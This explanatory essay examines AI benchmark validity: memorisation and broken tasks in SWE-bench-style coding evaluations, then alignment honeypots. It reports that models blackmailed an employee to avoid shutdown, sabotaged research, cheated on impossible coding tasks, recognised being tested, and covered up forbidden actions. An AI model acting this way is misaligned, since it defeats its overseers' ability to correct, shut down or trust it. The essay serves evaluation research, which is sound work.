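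GPT-5.2 seems to have learned the name from Django's release notes, not necessarily from the benchmark. A programmer who knows recent versions of Django might have chosen the same name. But this kind of knowledge doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet, because no release notes describe the fix.

A calculation with invented success rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose two models are equally skilled and both solve 90% of the 418 items not known to be flawed. One has no memory of the fixes and passes 10% of the 82 flawed items. The other remembers many of the unstated requirements and passes 50%. The first model scores 76.9% overall and the second scores 83.4%. This 6.5-point gap is larger than all the progress on the benchmark in the six months before the audit.

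The flawed items matter most when scores are very high. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 96.6% for Claude Opus 5.0 in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*. The model failed about 17 items, so it must have passed at least 65 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered the requirements, inferred them from conventions in the surrounding code, or guessed what a hidden test would check.

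Evaluators could test for memorisation by changing a requirement in the issue. If the issue specified a parameter called `update_only` and the model still wrote `edit_only`, it would probably be following a remembered fix. Kimi K3.1 Pro similarly applied a hidden rule that its task file contradicted.

### What do models know before they see the code?

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) measured recall across SWE-bench Verified. Human experts divided each issue into pieces of information ordered from general to specific. The researchers gave the model the item's identifier and a few of these pieces, but no access to the code, the fix or the tests, then revealed more pieces each round. After each round, they checked whether the model's answer contained details of the item that the prompt had not yet supplied.

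Each model gave such details for more than 65% of the items and produced concrete parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure is weaker evidence of recall because it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function. A model that knows Django well can often guess which file checks usernames without having seen the issue. Repeating the procedure on issues newer than the models would show how often a good guess looks like recall.

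The researchers then disguised the projects and asked the models to fix the bugs. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files and functions, changed the order of the code, and rewrote the code near each bug without changing its behaviour. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might be renamed `LedgerSuite`. The table shows the share of items solved.

| Model | Original | Reworded issue only | New names only | All four changes |
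|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 items with the most evidence of recall) | 56.7% | – | – | 42.3% |

New names caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the issue had little effect. This suggests that the models relied more on knowing the projects than on recognising the wording of the items. Some of the drop may also come from misleading names, since a reader would expect `QuerySet` to handle database queries and `LedgerSuite` to handle accounting.

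Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise simply made the work harder by applying it to 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This is only limited evidence that the disguise added no difficulty. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on the older items, and a similar loss here would be only about five issues, which chance could easily hide. The number of steps the model took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on the older items but only 8% on the newer ones, as we would expect if familiar names had been helping the model navigate the code.

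The drops of 6 to 14 points are therefore better evidence of models' familiarity with famous projects than of memorised answers. That familiarity helps people who work on Django, but not a company whose code has never been public.

### Comparing fixes and removing documentation

SWE Atlas, a set of 284 coding tasks from Scale AI, comes with a different check for memorisation. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, compared the models' successful solutions with the reference solutions, using the measure

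overlap = added lines that appear in both / added lines that appear in either.

On refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does, the average overlap was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, the average was between 0.08 and 0.11. The paper concludes that the models wrote their solutions independently.

This is convincing for the test-writing tasks. For refactoring, the paper reports that successful solutions share roughly a third to half of their added lines with the reference, but its measure implies a larger share. If two solutions add 30 lines each and have 20 in common, the overlap is 20 out of 40 distinct lines, or 0.5, even though two-thirds of each solution matches the other. High overlap doesn't prove memorisation, though, because refactoring often moves existing code, and most of the tasks specify the interface that the new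 code must have. Measuring overlap on tasks created after the models were trained would show how much to expect without memorisation. The overlap check would also miss a model that remembered one required name and wrote everything else itself, as with `edit_only`.

In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reading code from recalling its documentation. They asked four models questions about ten of the projects used in SWE-bench, such as where a program handles a certain kind of request. The models answered with no access to the project, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with the full project. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

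| Questions | No project | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 that depend on documentation | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models scored much higher with access to the code, so they were not just reciting from memory. But they scored 0.50 or more without seeing any of it, which suggests that they already knew a lot about these projects. That score somewhat overstates what they knew, because a third of the marks were for mentioning specific files and functions, and on the 100 documentation questions the models did better on this than on accuracy.

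A model can still recall material from its training after the documentation is removed, because the code keeps its original names. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing these with meaningless names as a next step. Judging by the effect of new names on SWE-bench Verified, this could matter more than removing the documentation did.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro contains longer tasks from public and private projects. According to the coding-tools vendor Morph, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into public, commercial and held-out sets. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, after the same search for contamination had found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

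The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI's coding agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review of each flagged task, five engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

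The withdrawal came no earlier than June 2026, since R&D World (2026) attributes the 80.3% score to Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated 9 June. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find fault with the benchmark, because its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%. But it had criticised SWE-bench Verified in much the same way, and its engineers described specific faults that others can check.

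As before, some tests demanded details that the task didn't specify, some task descriptions left out requirements, and a few pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found tests that checked too little, which can raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass, whereas overly strict tests can lower them. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

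*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should have an "audit trail", including audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would be especially useful for SWE-bench Pro, because it would show how much of the 57-point rise remains on sound tasks.

### What produced the rise?

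Better skill, recall, targeted training, faulty tests and changes in how developers ran the test could all have contributed. The published evidence gives a rough estimate for the test conditions and a minimum for the faulty tasks, but no estimate for recall, targeted training or skill.

The test conditions include the harness, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, solved 44.3% of the public tasks in a harness that Gupta and colleagues built. It predates the 23.3% record, so about 21 of the 57 points required no new model. Morph similarly reports that models score 15 to 30 points higher in developers' own harnesses than in a standard one.

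Some of the test environments also retained parts of the project's later history, where an agent could find the fix. Gupta and colleagues removed this material and tested the models again. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 6.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3, while most others barely changed. The largest drop under ordinary instructions was 14.4 points, for the open model Qwen3-Coder Next. As with other search-time contamination, solving a task by finding the fix demonstrates neither skill nor memorisation. Gupta and colleagues don't give the newest models' scores in the cleaned environments, so we can't subtract this effect from the 80.3%.

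At least 105 of the model's successes, or 14 points of its final score, must have come from tasks that the engineers called broken in their review. The score of 80.3% means about 587 successes, but only 482 tasks remain without the 249 broken ones. Even if the model passed every broken task whose main fault was lenient tests, it must also have passed at least 36 whose faults should have made success harder.

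Earlier models may have passed some of the faulty tasks too, so those tasks didn't necessarily cause 14 points of the rise. Their tests didn't change, so they could contribute to the rise only if newer models became better at passing them. Recall and guessing are two ways a model could do this. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 reasons about being graded at significant rates, which might help a model anticipate hidden tests.

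The evidence on recall is mixed. OpenAI found a few cases on SWE-bench Pro in February, before the highest scores were recorded. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, Anthropic screens SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and excludes any it flags from the headline scores of Claude Opus 4.7. *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's gains on SWE-bench remained under this kind of filtering at every threshold. Copied fixes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement, but filters for copied fixes can miss a remembered requirement. Disguising the projects, or changing the requirements as MaxxBench does, would be a useful further test.

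Targeted training could have had a large effect, as it did on the SWE-bench scores of the specialised models that Shibaev and colleagues tested. Comparing results on several benchmarks gives some clues. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) and *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) report results for Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. The table combines these results with those of Gupta and colleagues.

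| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 68.5% | 79.1% | 59.4% |
| DeepSWE | 61.3% | 68.8% | 74.5% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic solutions | 39.8% | 46.5% | 56.8% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, including code quality | 25.0% | 29.1% | 15.9% |
| APEX-SWE | 45.3% | 65.5% | 40.8% |

Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on all of these measures. Memorising SWE-bench Pro can't explain that, so at least some of the improvement applies to other coding tasks. Its lead of almost 20 points over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro is much less general, because GPT-5.5 scored higher on DeepSWE and on the basic version of Senior SWE-Bench. Anthropic may have trained more heavily for tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro, or the benchmarks may test different parts of programming. Gupta and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models from different companies.

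Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found a similar pattern for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that the model was roughly three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro and a month or two ahead on average across many other benchmarks. It noted that memorisation might have contributed.

Models that score similarly on one version of a benchmark can also score very differently on the next. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects and stricter standards for judging whether maintainers would accept the code. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Harder tasks should lower every score, but that doesn't explain why SWE-2 dropped 26 points and Claude Opus 5.5 only 9. SWE-2's skill may have been more closely tied to the older tasks, or it may always have been weaker at larger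 ones.

All these comparisons stay within programming, so they can't distinguish a broader ability from the effects of heavy training on varied coding work.

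## Do tests of good behaviour face the same problem?

Developers also test how their models behave, for example whether they deceive users or break rules to reach a goal. These alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, whereas a coding benchmark measures its ability. A good result has the same three possible explanations. The model may have a disposition to behave well that holds across situations, which is a form of generalisation. Its training data may have described a published scenario, from which it learned the approved response, or its developer may have trained it on situations like those in the test.

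### The blackmail test

In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, a model handles an organisation's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

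*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a longer account of the same work. It compares different kinds of training using this scenario and two others. In the other two, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each offers the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Pretraining for both finished before Anthropic published the scenario, which largely rules out memorisation as an explanation. Memorisation remains possible for later models, whose training data may include some of the many discussions of the test. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on it, but Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar dilemmas. Those perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence of a good disposition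 than an improvement in Sonnet 4 would be.

The researchers began by training Sonnet 4 for the test. They had Claude write thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the test's, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these had surprisingly little effect. They then generated new responses with a temporary instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses were more likely to explain why the model should behave well, and training on them worked much better.

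In the last type of training, called "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defences affect without human approval. The model discusses the trade-offs but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
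|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

The last row concerns a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the advice hardly helped, so the content of the answers evidently mattered a lot.

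### Why distance matters

Training on the advice and training on the largest set of similar dilemmas did equally well on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result there. Training on the dilemmas thus looks like shallow generalisation, since it improved behaviour on new honeypots but not on the wider audit.

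Success after direct training is hard to interpret because we would expect it whether the model had learned a general principle or only how to act in honeypots. Training on advice about a power grid is much less similar to the scenario with Kyle's emails, because the model is talking to a person, has no tools and has nothing to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this training has a 60% chance of greatly reducing blackmail if it teaches a broad disposition, and a 10% chance if it teaches only how to give advice. Seeing the reduction would then multiply the odds that the training taught a broad disposition by six.

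Researchers can create this distance by moving the training away from the test, as with the advice, or the test away from the training, as with the audit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. They created distance by holding back tests that used new scenarios from the same benchmark, a different domain, or a different format, such as tasks for an agent. The best methods also worked on these held-out tests and in audits conducted as long conversations. But each held-out test deliberately involved the same underlying failure as the training tests, so the results don't show that fixing one failure also fixes another.

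A model may represent two situations as more or less similar than they look to a person. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied models that were trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehaved elsewhere. Before that training, it measured how far the network's activity on each test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. In all twelve settings, the prompts that were further away produced less misbehaviour after training.

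The same measurement would be useful for the advice data. Many of its dilemmas are about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking norms or escaping oversight, which is also the temptation in the honeypots. They overlap because the process for writing the dilemmas began with a summary of the misbehaviour that worried the researchers. The researchers also compared many versions of their datasets on the honeypots. In Chollet's terms, the honeypots were new to the model but not to its developer, so the audit is more convincing evidence than the honeypots.

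The audit has limits too, since Anthropic designed it and tested its own models. Claude had also rewritten the advice with the constitution in view, so the advice and the dilemmas differed in more than distance. Rewriting the responses to the dilemmas in the same way would show how much of the advantage came from distance and how much from better answers.

The production models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

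### Documents, stories and names

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on material even less like the test. They used documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to address blackmail. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That rate is still far from safe, but the documents contained no examples of the test to copy. In a smaller model, the improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

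The models might have memorised the constitution without acting on it. The researchers found that models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, and concluded that the models had absorbed some of its content. That correlation is fairly weak evidence, because more training on the documents could improve both recall and behaviour. The fall in blackmail is better evidence, since being able to recite the constitution would not by itself stop a model from threatening Kyle.

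Changing the AI's name in a scenario works much like altering a test item. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude. A disposition that held across situations should not depend on a name. The researchers suspect that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted a fictional AI would.

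Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that a model's earlier training can also change what it learns from examples of good behaviour. Two of their models were trained on the same examples but adopted different values, because they had previously been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave. A test that closely resembled the examples might well miss that difference.

Seven months after Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's interpretability team gave a less hopeful account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team set new priorities partly because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

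The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of many methods they tried, and several others transferred badly. Their success with advice is therefore not a sign that the next training method will transfer too.

Good behaviour seems to transfer particularly poorly from conversation to action. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues blame a similar gap for the blackmail by Claude 4 models, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When they added descriptions of tools to such chats, behaviour on the honeypots improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were of no use in the conversations.

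### Training on health, testing elsewhere

A study from OpenAI provides evidence from outside Anthropic, although it too involves a developer testing its own models. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same amount of computation. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They then compared the models on 19 tests unrelated to health.

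The model with the health training did better on 17 of the 19 tests, and its average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. The table shows four of the tests, scored out of 100, with higher scores meaning better behaviour.

| Test | Usual training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
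| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The coding result is the most striking, because honest medical advice has little in common with admitting that a program can't be written. Practice on the test task can't easily explain it. But a score of 40 suggests that the model still cheated more often than not.

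Jagadeesh and colleagues checked other explanations with a second model, whose 5% came from twelve domains. Seven of ten selected tests improved significantly when they rewarded the beneficial traits, but none did when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. This suggests that the rewards, and not just the subject matter, caused the improvement.

They also found that the second model refused more often. Its refusal rate was 23.9% on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the model with the usual training, and 2.7% against 1.5% in everyday chats. A model can look safer on many tests just by refusing more. But when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the second model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals can't account for the whole gain.

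The gains were smaller on tests that used data from real conversations. The second model improved by an average of 9.1 points over all 53 tests in the main comparison, but by only 3.6 on the 16 that used such data, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the invented test scenarios may resemble the invented training conversations in ways that real users' messages don't.

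Unexpectedly, the second model also scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, with 30.5% compared with 23.4% for the model with the usual training. Honesty and caution may help with programming, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. The published error bars cover variation between test samples but not between runs. Repeating each run several times would show whether chance explains the difference. For the behavioural gains, chance is already a less likely explanation because the helpfulness version did not improve.

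### How behaviour differs from ability

Unlike an arithmetic problem, the security architect's question has many good answers. Alignment tests therefore often rely on people or language models to judge responses against written criteria. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, scored 24 models on a graded scale and had 100 people rate how realistic its scenarios were. Graded judgements make construct validity harder to establish, because a high score may reflect good judgement, excessive caution or a style that the grader likes. A model can also behave well because it is incompetent, for example if it misses the emails about Kyle's affair that it could have used for blackmail.

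A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Good results are even less informative if the developer keeps training until the model passes the tests. *nostalgebraist's shortform* makes this argument about Claude 4. Every model released this way will have passed most of its tests, whether its good behaviour is robust or brittle, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is close to 1. Only tests that don't influence the decision to stop training can avoid this problem, and a developer who sees a bad result on one of them will be tempted to keep training until the model passes it too.

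Averages also matter less for behaviour than for ability. A coding assistant that fails 1% of its tasks is very good, while an email agent that blackmails someone in 1% of shutdowns is unacceptable. Rare failures take many trials to detect. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. At a million tasks a day, that would be about 3,000 failures. A thousand variations on Kyle's emails are far from independent, so they are even weaker evidence about other situations.

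The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to estimate such rates without waiting for a failure to occur. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to calculate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from the structure a network acquires in training. The method still lacks several necessary parts. If it worked, it could estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in any test, though the estimate would still depend on an accurate description of the situations the model will face.
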